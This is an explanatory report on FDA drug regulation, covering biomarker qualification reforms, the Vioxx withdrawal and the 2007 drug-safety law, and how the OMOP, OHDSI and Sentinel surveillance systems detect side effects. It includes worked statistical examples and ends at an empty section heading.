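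The desire for secrecy has a similar effect. According to Pink Sheet, Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official, told the meeting that academic groups and small technology firms do not want to publish details of tools they regard as proprietary. Drug companies also worry that including an experimental marker in a trial might produce results that count against their drug.

Early versions of the Cures Act included a second, proprietary qualification pathway, which industry favoured and the FDA opposed because it lacked the resources. John Stone, who worked on the Act as a congressional aide, said that some of the excitement went away when that pathway was dropped from the bill. It would have rewarded the companies that paid for qualification by giving them a better test than their rivals, but the rivals could not have relied on that qualification and would have had to repeat the work.

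### Tools that did well without qualification

C-Path defends the wider effort by arguing that a tool can be useful long before the FDA qualifies it, or without qualification at all. One of its examples is a symptom questionnaire for myelofibrosis, a rare bone marrow cancer. Companies were using several versions of it, and the FDA asked C-Path to get them to agree on one. In March 2016 a panel that included a patient, clinicians, drug companies and the FDA settled the wording. C-Path did not seek qualification, but the questionnaire has since been licensed more than 50 times for use in trials, and the FDA lists it in a public compendium of outcome assessments.

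A second example is a test that detects clumps of the protein alpha-synuclein in spinal fluid, a sign of Parkinson's disease. C-Path's Parkinson's consortium asked the FDA for a letter of support on 1 May 2024 and received it on 19 August. That was less than a third of the time the agency has recently spent on a letter of intent. The Michael J. Fox Foundation, a Parkinson's charity, has since funded 15 studies that will use the test and share their data.

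C-Path chose these cases itself, and Bauer and colleagues concede that part of their evidence for the letter's effect is anecdotal. Still, 50 licences are more convincing than the record of C-Path's qualified questionnaires, and they suggest that bringing the FDA and companies together to agree sometimes matters more than the formal ruling. This probably works best where companies already use some version of a tool and only need to standardise it. Companies are harder to persuade when a new marker might stop one of their drugs, and they then have more reason to want the FDA's commitment in writing.

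Safety biomarkers have also done better than the rest. They made up 18 of the 61 accepted projects but four of the eight qualified by July 2025, so the FDA had qualified 22% of them, against 9% of the others. By May 2026, they made up five of the 11 qualified. Collins and colleagues concluded that the programme suited safety markers and served surrogate endpoints poorly. The numbers are too small to prove much, but there are good reasons to expect the difference. Many companies can use the same marker of kidney or liver injury, and a mistake does less harm when the marker only supplements existing tests. An endpoint that speeds up approval is worth more to a company, so it has a stronger reason to develop one for its own drug.

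### Proposals for reform in 2026

Most of the proposals to fix the programme come from people who have used it. The working group convened by Friends of Cancer Research included two of the Genentech staff who wrote the study of outcome assessments, one of the Collins team, Montalto, and Klaus Romero of C-Path. They know the procedure well, but their agreement with the two studies does not independently confirm the findings. The companies in the group would also gain from easier qualification.

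Their main proposal is to replace the single decision with four tiers. In the first tier, the FDA would recognise that a method measures something reliably, regardless of what the measurement may mean for patients. The second would recognise early evidence that the marker is biologically plausible. The third would cover lower-risk uses across drug programmes, such as choosing patients, and riskier uses within a single programme. The fourth would be full qualification for a context of use. An applicant could enter at whichever tier its evidence supported.

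One argument for tiers is that different groups could do different parts of the work. Rasika Kalamegham of Genentech, who co-wrote the outcome study, said at a briefing in June that the people who build a measuring tool are rarely the clinical experts who can show that it matters. Pink Sheet's *Tiered, Risk-Based Approach Could Increase US FDA Biomarker Qualification Utility* quotes her as saying that with tiers, each could "contribute what they can, and then leave it for the next entity". Tiers would also shorten the wait for some kind of answer. In the invented example, the shared kidney test failed because of that wait. The Reagan-Udall Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the FDA, included a tiered plan in a March 2026 report on rare diseases.

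The outcome assessments give reason to doubt that tiers would help. When the FDA qualified them for exploratory use, it in effect gave them a lower tier, and companies made little use of it. The working group would presumably answer that the FDA never defined what a "measure" could be used for, whereas each tier would have stated uses. But reviewers would have to honour the tiers, and that is already the weak point of qualification. Formal tiers would also need an act of Congress, because section 507 defines qualification as a single determination on a complete package.

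Other reformers want qualification to be funded partly from the fees that drug companies pay the FDA under a law that Congress renews every five years. The fees come with performance goals for reviewing applications but not for qualification, so experts who do both tend to put applications first. Collins and colleagues proposed spending some of the fee money on qualification, and Representative Diana DeGette, a co-author of the Cures Act, called for the renewal to "lock in resources for biomarker qualification".

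The draft agreement for 2028 to 2032, which the FDA published in August 2026, seems to fall short of that. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes a promise to bring lessons from biomarker qualification into routine review, but no money set aside for qualification itself. The draft expands a programme for developing new endpoints in rare diseases, but the programme's pilot accepted only endpoints attached to an active IND, so it strengthened the route that companies already prefer. The terms may still change, because Congress must pass the renewal before the current law expires on 30 September 2027 (Holland & Knight, 2026).

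On 12 May 2026 the FDA announced its own initiative, a biomarker "incubator". FDA staff would gather data on a marker from many sources and analyse the data themselves, including for markers that nobody is trying to qualify. The first project concerns six urine markers of kidney injury in people. AgencyIQ reported that it will add to a collection of data that C-Path already holds, using results that companies have already sent to the FDA and others that the agency will ask them to volunteer. This removes part of the incentive problem, since the agency does the analysis and a company only has to hand over data it already has, but the company still has no particular reason to do so.

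All of these plans need FDA staff. At a meeting in December 2025, the agency's representatives said that shortages were delaying qualification because the right experts were unavailable. The FDA still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, after a mass departure of staff the year before (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Janet Woodcock, who has left the agency, said in February that patient groups, professional societies and industry would have to lead on biomarkers for the next few years. "There's no necessity it is FDA," she said. These groups can gather evidence and agree on methods, as they did for myelofibrosis, but only the FDA can qualify a tool, so a consortium that produces a complete package will still have to wait until the agency has staff to review it.

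## What did the Vioxx withdrawal change?

Most tools that go through qualification are for use before a drug goes on sale. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA much more power over drugs already on sale, largely because of the painkiller Vioxx. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it worldwide on 30 September 2004, after a trial showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks, strokes and other blood clots. About 20 million people had reportedly taken it.

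### A painkiller meant to spare the stomach

Older anti-inflammatory painkillers, such as naproxen, block two forms of an enzyme, COX-1 and COX-2, and can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding. Vioxx (rofecoxib) blocks mainly COX-2, which is present in inflamed tissue, and researchers hoped it would relieve pain with less harm to the stomach. The FDA approved it in May 1999 for osteoarthritis, acute pain and menstrual symptoms, according to the agency's *Vioxx (rofecoxib)* (2004).

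Sandra Kweder, then acting head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, later explained the decision to approve Vioxx at a Senate Finance Committee hearing (*FDA, Merck, and Vioxx*, 2005). The FDA had given the drug a six-month priority review because it might be easier on the stomach. Early trials showed fewer ulcers, but the agency told Merck that this was not enough to claim the drug was safer, since many ulcers cause no symptoms. An FDA reviewer noted a theoretical risk of clots and heart attacks and wrote that only a larger set of data could settle the question. The agency's data on about 5,000 patients showed no such risk, and Kweder said the FDA often approved drugs with safety questions still open.

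### Did Vioxx cause heart attacks, or did naproxen prevent them?

Merck had already started a larger trial, VIGOR, to prove the stomach benefit. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx, at 50 mg a day, or naproxen. The Vioxx patients had about half as many serious stomach problems, but they had 20 heart attacks, compared with four among the naproxen patients. Since the two groups were the same size, the risk of a heart attack was five times as high on Vioxx.

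VIGOR compared Vioxx with naproxen and had no placebo group. Drazen (2005), the editor of the journal that published the trial, wrote that Vioxx might have caused heart attacks, naproxen might have prevented them, or the difference might have been due to chance. The trial's investigators favoured the second explanation, and naproxen does hinder clotting somewhat as aspirin does. But if Vioxx was harmless, naproxen must have prevented about four in five heart attacks to produce the observed difference. Because there were so few cases, the true ratio of the heart attack rate on Vioxx to the rate on naproxen could have been as low as 1.7, and naproxen would then have had to prevent only about 40%. The investigators' explanation was therefore hard to rule out, though it depended on a generous reading of the numbers.

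The published article also understated the difference. Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005) reported in *Expression of Concern* that the article had left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group, giving 17 instead of 20. An internal memorandum showed that at least two investigators had known of the three cases four and a half months before publication. The omission also made the danger look confined to patients whose heart history meant they should have been taking aspirin. Among the other patients, the full count was 12 heart attacks on Vioxx and four on naproxen, compared with nine and four in the article's data. According to CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, Merck replied that the three cases came after a cut-off date fixed in advance. Such dates are a reasonable safeguard against choosing convenient data, but the investigators could still have told readers about the later cases.

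The FDA published the full count in 2001. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, a 2002 reanalysis of VIGOR that used previously unpublished data from the agency's reports found a statistically significant increase in serious clots. So for a while, the FDA had better evidence than doctors could find in medical journals.

The FDA was slow to act on this evidence. Merck gave the agency its findings in June 2000, but the label did not change until April 2002. The new label included advice not to take the high dose for more than five days. Kweder conceded that such a change normally takes several months at most, and said the FDA had been collecting more data from Merck in the meantime. Merck kept promoting Vioxx, and in 2003 it spent $160 million advertising the drug directly to consumers and sold $2.5 billion worth.

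### The APPROVe trial

Merck's APPROVe trial settled the question of whether Vioxx harmed the heart, but it was designed to test whether the drug could stop polyps from growing back in the bowel. It gave patients either 25 mg of Vioxx or a placebo for up to three years. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reported the results for the heart.

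| | VIGOR | APPROVe |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 8,076 with rheumatoid arthritis | 2,586 with a history of bowel polyps |
| Daily dose of Vioxx | 50 mg | 25 mg |
| Comparison | Naproxen | Placebo |
| Events counted | Heart attacks | Heart attacks, strokes and other clots |
| Patients with an event | 20 on Vioxx, 4 on naproxen | 46 on Vioxx, 26 on placebo |
| Relative risk (95% confidence interval) | 5.0 (1.7 to 20.1) | 1.92 (1.19 to 3.11) |

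Naproxen could not explain this result, because the comparison group took placebo. The dose was also the highest Merck recommended for long-term use, half of what the VIGOR patients took. For every 1,000 patients treated for a year, about 15 on Vioxx and 8 on placebo had a clot. Merck ended the trial two months early, as its outside safety board had recommended, and withdrew the drug the same day.

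The FDA had not ordered the withdrawal. Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, said the company could have kept selling Vioxx with a new label but chose not to because patients had other treatments, according to KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*. Merck's shares fell 27% that day.

Bresalier and colleagues wrote that the extra risk became apparent only after 18 months, which would have reassured the many people who had taken Vioxx for less time. The journal corrected the paper in 2006. NEJM Clinician (2006) quoted its statistical consultant, who said one could not conclude that a shorter course was safe. The trial's final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), reported a relative risk of 1.79 for heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death, and found the data compatible with a risk that began early.

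### How many people did Vioxx harm?

After VIGOR, David Graham, an epidemiologist in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, began a study with Kaiser Permanente, a large health insurer and hospital system in California, without waiting for Merck's other trials. According to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*, it covered 1.39 million patient records, including those of 26,748 people who took Vioxx. The study took nearly three years. In August 2004 Graham's team reported that heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths were 3.7 times as common on high-dose Vioxx as on its main competitor, Celebrex, and 1.5 times as common on the lower dose.

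In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, Graham (2004) told the Senate Finance Committee that managers had pressed him to soften his conclusions. He said that Vioxx had caused nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States, and called this figure extremely conservative. Using the risks from the VIGOR and APPROVe trials, he raised the estimate to between 88,000 and 139,000, and said that 30% to 40% of those affected had probably died.

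Such an estimate is the extra risk per year multiplied by the total time patients spent on the drug. In APPROVe, the Vioxx group had about 6.5 more heart events per 1,000 patients per year than the placebo group. At that rate, 20 million users would have to take Vioxx for about nine months each to reach 100,000 extra cases. This is possible, but the calculation assumes ordinary users faced the same extra risk as the trial's patients, whose average age was 59.

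Kweder objected that "these are not real deaths" but the output of a mathematical model. She pointed out that the two groups in VIGOR had died at the same rate. In APPROVe, ten people died in each group. Neither trial had enough deaths to rule out a difference, but Graham's estimate of deaths rests on much weaker evidence than his estimate of heart attacks. Kweder also said that critics were ignoring the stomach bleeding that Vioxx prevented. She added that in Graham's own study, the lower dose of Vioxx carried a similar risk to ordinary doses of naproxen and diclofenac, another common painkiller. If so, some of the people who had heart attacks on Vioxx might also have had them on another drug. The evidence seems to support an estimate of tens of thousands of extra heart attacks, but not a more precise number.

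### Why the FDA did not find out sooner

The FDA relied heavily on voluntary reports that doctors and patients sent to the agency or the manufacturer. These reports work best when a side effect is rare. Graham's earlier work had helped to remove drugs that caused sudden liver failure, which is unusual enough that a doctor would suspect the drug. Heart attacks are common among the older people who take arthritis drugs, so a doctor has little reason to blame a painkiller for one. Voluntary reports also do not show how many people took the drug without harm, which the FDA needs to know to calculate the rate of a side effect.

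In general, the FDA also could not require a company to study a drug it had already approved. Senator John Breaux pressed Kweder on why the agency had never asked for a trial of heart risk. She answered that Merck's other trials would also reveal heart attacks, and that there were few good ways to design a trial to study heart risk. The FDA therefore depended on a trial of bowel polyps that Merck was running for its own reasons.

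The third weakness was how the agency divided authority. The Office of Drug Safety was in the same FDA centre as the Office of New Drugs, but only the Office of New Drugs could act against a drug. Graham called this a conflict of interest, because the people who had approved a drug had to decide whether they had been wrong. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that two medical professors who reviewed documents for the Senate committee generally agreed with his criticisms. Kweder said that the two offices worked closely together and that scientists always disagree, but she did not object to an independent safety office.

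Graham also complained that FDA officials treated a drug as safe until someone proved with 95% certainty that it was not. He was right that this standard puts the burden of proof in the wrong place for a common drug with a possibly fatal side effect. But for the high dose of Vioxx, the difference in VIGOR had already met the standard, and the main obstacle was the dispute over whether Vioxx had caused harm or naproxen had protected patients.

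### The Institute of Medicine's report and the 2007 act

In November 2004 the FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the government on health, to examine the drug-safety system. Graham told the senators to expect nothing meaningful from this, since earlier reviews had changed little. The institute's *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007), released in September 2006, agreed with much of his diagnosis. Its committee found that the FDA lacked money, that its drug centre had a dysfunctional culture, and that its powers over companies were unclear. According to its introduction, the committee did not try to settle whether there was a safety crisis or investigate how the FDA had handled individual drugs (Institute of Medicine (2007)).

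The committee wanted the FDA to keep reassessing a drug for as long as it was on sale. Congress took up several of its recommendations in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which became law in September 2007.

| Recommendation of the Institute of Medicine | In the 2007 act? |
|---|---|
| Let the FDA require studies after approval | Yes, for serious risks |
| Let the FDA require safety programmes and restrict distribution | Yes |
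| Fine companies that do not comply | Yes |
| Watch for side effects actively, using large health databases | Yes |
| Make companies register trials and post results | Yes, for most trials after Phase 1 |
| Give safety staff joint authority over approved drugs | No |
| Appoint the commissioner for a fixed six-year term | No |
| Mark new drugs with a symbol and restrict their advertising, usually for two years | No |
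| Pay for safety work from taxes in preference to company fees | In part: the act increased both |

Section 901 of the act, quoted in the law blog Blackstone Today (2010), lets the FDA require a study or trial to assess a known serious risk, to assess signals of a serious risk, or to identify an unexpected serious risk when data point to one. The FDA must first conclude that side-effect reports and active surveillance would not be enough. It can also order a change to a drug's label if it cannot reach agreement with the company within a short fixed period. The discussions over Vioxx's label had gone on for most of two years.

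The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 lets the FDA require risk management plans, called risk evaluation and mitigation strategies, that can include patient guides and limits on distribution. The act also told the FDA to build an active surveillance system, which became Sentinel, and created the Reagan-Udall Foundation to support the agency's research.

The changes inside the FDA were smaller. Senator Charles Grassley, who had chaired the Vioxx hearing, co-sponsored a bill to move safety monitoring into a separate centre, but Congress did not adopt it. The Institute of Medicine had not asked for a separate centre, though its committee said one might become necessary if other reforms fell short, according to the Pink Sheet's *FDA Drug Safety Reforms Not Enough To Fix Problems, IoM Committee Says*.

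The power to require studies might not have saved many Vioxx patients. APPROVe began enrolling in February 2000 and produced its result in September 2004. If the FDA had ordered a placebo trial when it received the VIGOR results in June 2000, the result might not have come any sooner. The power to change the label would have let the FDA warn doctors earlier, but Graham said the 2002 label had no effect on how often they prescribed the high dose. Active surveillance had more promise, because health records already contained the evidence. But Graham's Kaiser study still took almost three years, so the FDA needed a standing system to answer such questions much faster.

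### What Vioxx did not start

The FDA published its Critical Path report in 2004, six months before the Vioxx withdrawal, so the initiative was not a response to it. The scandal at first contributed to the initiative's slow start, but later it helped. The report had mostly concerned the years before a drug reaches the market. The Congressional Research Service's *Drug Safety* (2007) shows that the FDA listed Critical Path projects in its January 2007 reply to the Institute of Medicine, including work on predicting toxicity, detecting risks to the heart and preventing liver injury. The initiative, which the FDA had launched to speed up development, had become part of its safety programme as well.

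The 2007 act had other causes besides Vioxx. In 2004 there was a second public dispute, over evidence that some antidepressants increased suicidal thoughts in children. The law that let the FDA collect fees from drug companies was also due to expire in September 2007, so Congress had to pass a drug bill that year anyway. Vioxx gave Congress a reason to put safety powers in the bill, which also contained section 566, the provision on Critical Path partnerships.

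### Was the FDA too close to the companies?

Grassley said that the FDA's relationship with drug companies was "far too cozy". Graham testified that the drug centre saw the industry as its client. Evidence at the hearing included minutes of a discussion between Merck and the FDA after the withdrawal, which recorded that Merck would critique Graham's unpublished paper in a teleconference with the agency. On this view, bringing regulators and companies together in consortia would make the problem worse.

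Kweder replied that critics had made the same charge before and that the government's inspector general had looked into it. The share of approved drugs that later came off the market had stayed at 2.7% for decades, including after companies began paying fees for reviews. This is decent evidence that the FDA had not started approving more bad drugs, but it does not show how quickly the agency acted on them. Graham's example was the diabetes drug Rezulin, which could destroy the liver. It came off the market in Britain in December 1997 and in the United States in March 2000. Kweder also defended listening to Merck, saying the company knew more about its drug than anyone else. That is a good reason to hear its criticisms, but Graham's complaint was that his own managers had tried to change his conclusions.

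The Institute of Medicine explained the FDA's deference differently. The agency had no clear power to compel companies, so it had to rely on "the prospect of productive negotiations with industry" and needed to stay on good terms with them. The committee therefore recommended stronger powers for the FDA and a new partnership in which the government, drug companies, insurers and consumer groups would plan safety studies together. The committee's explanation is convincing for the delay over the Vioxx label, but it does not show why managers would resist their own staff's findings.

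The committee was more worried about money. Like Goozner, it thought that company fees favoured fast reviews over safety, and it noted that they supplied over half of the drug centre's funding. It wanted Congress to fund the new safety work mainly from taxes and, if fees were needed, to loosen the restrictions on them. According to the Department of Health and Human Services, the 2007 act authorised more money from both taxes and fees, so the companies that sold the drugs still paid part of the cost of monitoring them after approval.

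## How were shared systems for detecting drug side effects built, and what did they show?

Congress wanted the FDA to get answers faster than David Graham had in his Vioxx study, and the 2007 act required the new surveillance system to have data on 25 million patients by July 2010 and 100 million by July 2012. Insurers already held suitable records, because they keep a claim for nearly every prescription and hospital stay. But nobody had measured how often an analysis of such records gives the right answer, so the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP), which drug companies paid for, studied how reliable the methods were. Insurers also had good reasons not to hand over their members' files, so the FDA built Sentinel, a network in which each insurer keeps its own records and runs the agency's queries on them.

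### A partnership with the FDA in the chair

OMOP was a five-year project that ended in 2013. It was managed by the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health (FNIH), a charity that supports the government's medical research agency. Its partners were the FDA, several drug companies and healthcare providers (FNIH, *Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership*), and the drug industry funded it (Pink Sheet, *OMOP May Seek To Partner With Mini-Sentinel On Drug Safety*). The FDA chaired the executive board through Janet Woodcock, by then director of its drug centre (PR Newswire, *The Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership*). The board had 12 members according to OMOP's own slides (Scarnecchia, 2011) and 10 according to slides by one of its investigators (Ryan, 2012).

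The FDA had remained an adviser to C-Path's kidney consortium because it would later have to judge the results. It could chair OMOP because OMOP had no drug or test to submit for approval. The companies had a greater conflict of interest, since any surveillance system would raise alarms about their products and they stood to gain from research showing that many alarms were false. The main protection was that OMOP published its software and its list of test drugs so that outsiders could repeat the experiments.

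### One format for many databases

Insurers and hospitals record the same event in different ways. An insurer's record of a prescription might contain a package code, a date and a number of days' supply, while a hospital might have a doctor's order naming the drug and the dose. A common data model is a fixed set of tables and codes into which each data holder translates its records. In OMOP's model, both records become the same kind of row, which lists the patient, the drug, and the start and end dates. A researcher can then write one program and run it on every database.

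The translation still requires judgement. Scarnecchia's slides list 35 definitions for 10 medical outcomes. A researcher might count every patient with a diagnosis code for a heart attack, or only those who were also admitted to hospital. Hospital admission can itself be defined in different ways. According to *The impact of standardizing the definition of visits*, two American claims databases differed in how many admissions their raw data contained, partly because their owners had processed the same billing forms by different rules. If each had kept its own rule when converting to OMOP's model, the converted tables would have had the same structure but different definitions of an admission.

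### Testing the methods on drugs with known answers

OMOP tested the methods on drugs whose effects doctors already knew. In *Empirical assessment of methods for risk identification in healthcare data* (2012), Ryan, Madigan and colleagues ran eight methods on 53 drug–outcome pairs in ten databases that covered more than 130 million people. Some of the pairs were known harms, and the rest had no evidence of harm.

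The researchers scored each method by the area under a curve (AUC), which is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen harmful pair above a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect method scores 1, and *Methods for drug safety signal detection* describes a score of 0.5 as identical to random guessing. The best method scored 0.77. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, every method wrongly flagged more than 18% of the harmless pairs. When the researchers tightened the threshold until only 10% of harmless pairs were flagged, the methods detected between 9% and 33% of the harmful ones.

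OMOP later enlarged the test to 165 harmful and 234 harmless pairs. Other researchers have used this set with their own data, and even a large database can have too few patients to test most of the pairs. *Using Rich Data on Comorbidities in Case-Control Study Design* included only pairs for which its hospital records gave at least an even chance of detecting a near-doubling of risk (an odds ratio of 1.9), about the size of the effect that Merck's APPROVe trial found for Vioxx. Only 94 of the 399 pairs qualified.

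The choice of database could also reverse a study's result. In *Evaluating the Impact of Database Heterogeneity on Observational Study Results*, Madigan, Ryan and colleagues (2013) applied the same method to different databases. With a cohort design, which compares people who take a drug with people who do not, 11 of the 53 drug-outcome pairs went from a statistically significant decrease in risk in one database to a significant increase in another. With a self-controlled design, which compares each patient's time on the drug with the same patient's time off it, 19 of the 53 reversed. An FDA reviewer using one of these databases could have concluded that a drug protected patients, while a colleague using another concluded that it harmed them.

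Databases still often disagree about the same drug. *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series for Drug Safety Signal Detection* reports a test of the self-controlled method on 162 pairs of drugs and possible side effects, each already known to be harmful or harmless, in two American databases, one British and one French. All four gave the same answer for only 33.5% of the pairs. Combining the results did not solve the problem. Counting a drug as dangerous if any one database flagged it caught 88% of the harmful pairs but cleared only 41% of the harmless ones. Requiring all four to flag it cleared 90% of the harmless pairs but caught just 13% of the harmful ones. Some of the disagreement came from small patient numbers, but agreement rose only to 46% for pairs with enough patients in every database.

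### How calibration works

A p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the drug had no effect and any difference between groups were due to chance. In insurance records, groups also differ because doctors choose which patients get which drug. If sicker patients tend to get a drug, they will have more heart attacks even if the drug has no effect, and adding more patients will make the wrong answer look more certain without correcting it.

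Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014) proposed a correction, called empirical calibration, in *Interpreting observational studies*. The researcher runs the same analysis on many negative controls, which are drugs believed not to cause the outcome. The average of their results estimates the bias, and their spread shows how much the bias varies from drug to drug. The researcher then checks whether the result for the drug under study stands out from the results for the controls.

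Suppose an analysis finds that a new drug multiplies the risk of liver injury by 1.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 2.0. Taken at face value, the p-value is about 0.00002, which looks conclusive. The researcher then runs the analysis on a set of harmless drugs. Their results should centre on 1.0, but they centre on 1.3, and 95% of them lie between about 0.9 and 1.9. The calculation uses logarithms, because risk ratios multiply:

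- The new drug's result is 0.470 (the logarithm of 1.6), and the harmless drugs average 0.262 (the logarithm of 1.3). The difference is 0.208.
- The uncertainty combines the spread of the harmless drugs, 0.194, with the new drug's own sampling error, 0.110. The square root of the sum of their squares is 0.223.
- The new drug therefore lies 0.208 ÷ 0.223 = 0.93 standard deviations from a typical harmless drug, for a p-value of about 0.35.

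The result is no longer unusual, since about one harmless drug in six would produce one at least as high. When Schuemie and colleagues applied the correction to published findings, at least 54% of those with a p-value below 0.05 were no longer significant.

The biases in real studies can be as large as in the example. *Risk of aortic aneurysm and dissection following exposure to fluoroquinolones* examined whether these antibiotics damage the aorta, the body's main artery. Its negative controls appeared on average to raise the risk by 18%, 21% and 31% in three databases. Even a small bias can mislead in a large study. In *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases*, the negative controls were off by only about 2% on average, yet 10 of the 22 were statistically significant before calibration and none were afterwards.

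Calibration assumes that the bias affecting the harmless drugs also affects the drug under study. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* describes this as the controls and the outcome of interest sharing a causal structure. If doctors avoid one drug in patients with weak hearts but prescribe the controls freely, the correction will be wrong. Calibration also makes real harms harder to detect. If the drug in the example truly raised the risk of liver injury by a quarter, calibration would have missed it.

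Former OMOP researchers later checked whether calibration makes results from different databases agree. They made 2,570 drug comparisons in each of four databases, and *Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration* reports that the results were reasonably consistent for 58% before calibration and 83% after. Some of this improvement probably comes from wider margins of error, which make the same disagreement count for less.

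### What happened to OMOP's work

In 2013 the nonprofit Reagan-Udall Foundation launched Innovation in Medical Evidence Development and Surveillance (IMEDS), a programme that took over OMOP's research. The Reagan-Udall Foundation (2021) lists AstraZeneca, Eli Lilly, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Novartis and Pfizer among its supporters that year. IMEDS later became mainly a way for drug companies to pay for safety studies in Sentinel's network, which they could not otherwise access.

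Many of the researchers carried on in Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI), an open international network whose members convert their records to OMOP's data model and run each other's programs. It had 52 databases by 2016 and 544 data sources by 2025, according to *OMOP Common Data Model* by the software vendor IntuitionLabs. "Data sources" may be a looser count than "databases", so the growth may be smaller than it looks. OHDSI members use the network partly to repeat other people's studies. For example, *Glucagon‐Like Peptide 1 Receptor Agonists and Chronic Lower Respiratory Disease* repeats a study of GLP-1 drugs and lung disease by Albogami and colleagues. The results were consistent overall, though one database showed no effect for the GLP-1 class.

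### How a Sentinel query works

The FDA launched the Sentinel Initiative in May 2008. It began with a pilot, Mini-Sentinel, and the full system started in February 2016, according to the FDA's history of the programme. Harvard Pilgrim Health Care, a Massachusetts insurer, has run the operations centre under contract. Sentinel is a distributed data network, in which each data holder keeps its own records, runs the same query and returns only summary results. The Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) lists these steps:

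1. Before anyone asks a question, each insurer or health system converts its records into Sentinel's common data model, which is separate from OMOP's. The operations centre checks the quality of the result.
2. The FDA chooses a question, such as whether one drug causes more bleeding than another.
3. The operations centre assembles a program from standard, reusable parts and sends it to the data partners.
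4. Each partner runs the program on its own computers. Patients' records stay where they are.
5. The partners return summary results, such as the number of patients and the number of bleeds in each age group.
6. The operations centre combines the results into a report for the FDA, which later makes the findings public.

Analysts can calculate a simple rate by adding up counts, but to adjust for many differences between patients at once, they ordinarily need every record in one place. *A Query Workflow Design to Perform Automatable Distributed Regression Analysis* describes a method that avoids this, built for Sentinel when it had 18 data partners. Each partner calculates intermediate totals from its own records, and the centre combines them and sends back an improved estimate. Software moves the files, and the process repeats until the estimate stops changing.

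Patients do not consent to these queries, and no ethics committee reviews them. The FDA conducts them as public health surveillance under its own authority, using claims data without identifying details, as *Stroke and Bleeding Risks With Non–Vitamin K Oral Anticoagulants* explains for a later study with five data partners.

### Bleeding on dabigatran

Dabigatran is a blood thinner that prevents strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. After it went on sale in late 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. Doctors had known for decades that the older drug, warfarin, causes bleeding, so they had less reason to report it. The FDA used Mini-Sentinel to compare how often patients on each drug bled.

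Southworth, Reichman and Unger (2013) reported the Mini-Sentinel result in *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding*. Among patients new to each drug, there were 1.6 stomach and bowel bleeds per 100,000 days of treatment on dabigatran and 3.5 on warfarin. For bleeding inside the skull, the rates were 0.8 and 2.4. The table shows how data from several insurers combine into such a rate, using three invented insurers whose totals match the published rates for stomach and bowel bleeds.

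| Insurer | Bleeds on dabigatran | Days on dabigatran | Bleeds on warfarin | Days on warfarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 400,000 | 70 | 2,000,000 |
| B | 5 | 350,000 | 56 | 1,500,000 |
| C | 4 | 250,000 | 14 | 500,000 |
| Total | 16 | 1,000,000 | 140 | 4,000,000 |
| Rate per 100,000 days | 1.6 | | 3.5 | |

The operations centre needs only the four numbers in each row. The annual rates are about 6 bleeds per 1,000 patients on dabigatran and 13 on warfarin.

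These were crude rates, unadjusted for age, kidney disease, earlier bleeds or other medicines. Suppose both drugs are equally risky, and patients under 75 bleed at a rate of 1 per 100,000 days and older patients at a rate of 5. If younger patients account for 85% of the days on dabigatran but only 37.5% of the days on warfarin, the overall rates are 1.6 and 3.5. The age difference alone would produce the result. The real difference in age was surely smaller than this, but doctors often try a new drug first on patients they consider less fragile. Insurance claims also miss aspirin bought without a prescription, and aspirin causes bleeding.

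In a better-adjusted study, Graham and colleagues (2015) matched more than 134,000 Medicare patients on the two drugs for their recorded characteristics. In *Cardiovascular, Bleeding, and Mortality Risks in Elderly Medicare Patients Treated With Dabigatran or Warfarin*, they found that bleeding inside the skull was about a third as common on dabigatran as on warfarin, which agreed with Mini-Sentinel. Serious stomach and bowel bleeding, however, was 28% more common on dabigatran, the opposite of Mini-Sentinel's result. Some of this reversal may be due to the older patients in Graham's study. The quick query still showed the FDA that the surge of reports did not mean dabigatran caused far more bleeding than warfarin, but it was a poor guide to the smaller difference in stomach bleeding.

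### How big Sentinel is and who pays

By July 2014 Mini-Sentinel held data on 178 million people, well over Congress's target. That total included everyone who had ever appeared in the records, but only 48 million were still enrolled with a data partner, according to The Incidental Economist's *The FDA's big data, postmarket drug surveillance program*. The lower figure matters for new drugs because the FDA can only follow their effects in people whose insurers are still sending claims.

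The Sentinel Initiative (2025) reported that its system was gaining new data on 138.7 million people in October 2025. The system had 541.5 million patient identifiers in total, more than the population of the United States, because people who change insurers can get a second identifier. About 405 million patients had at least one day of both medical and drug coverage. Together they had 1.5 billion years of data, an average of less than four years each, which is too short for studying a drug that might cause cancer a decade later.

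Taxes and the fees that drug companies pay the FDA fund Sentinel. In 2019 the agency planned contracts worth up to $220 million to expand it into three centres, one to run queries, one to develop new methods and one to work with outside researchers, according to Citeline's *US FDA's Sentinel To Begin Expansion This Fall* and the FDA. The companies have asked for a clearer account of the costs. In negotiations over the next five years of fees, they said that their money was meant to add to public funding, not replace it, according to the FDA's minutes of 10 December 2025.

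### Does the FDA act on what it learns?

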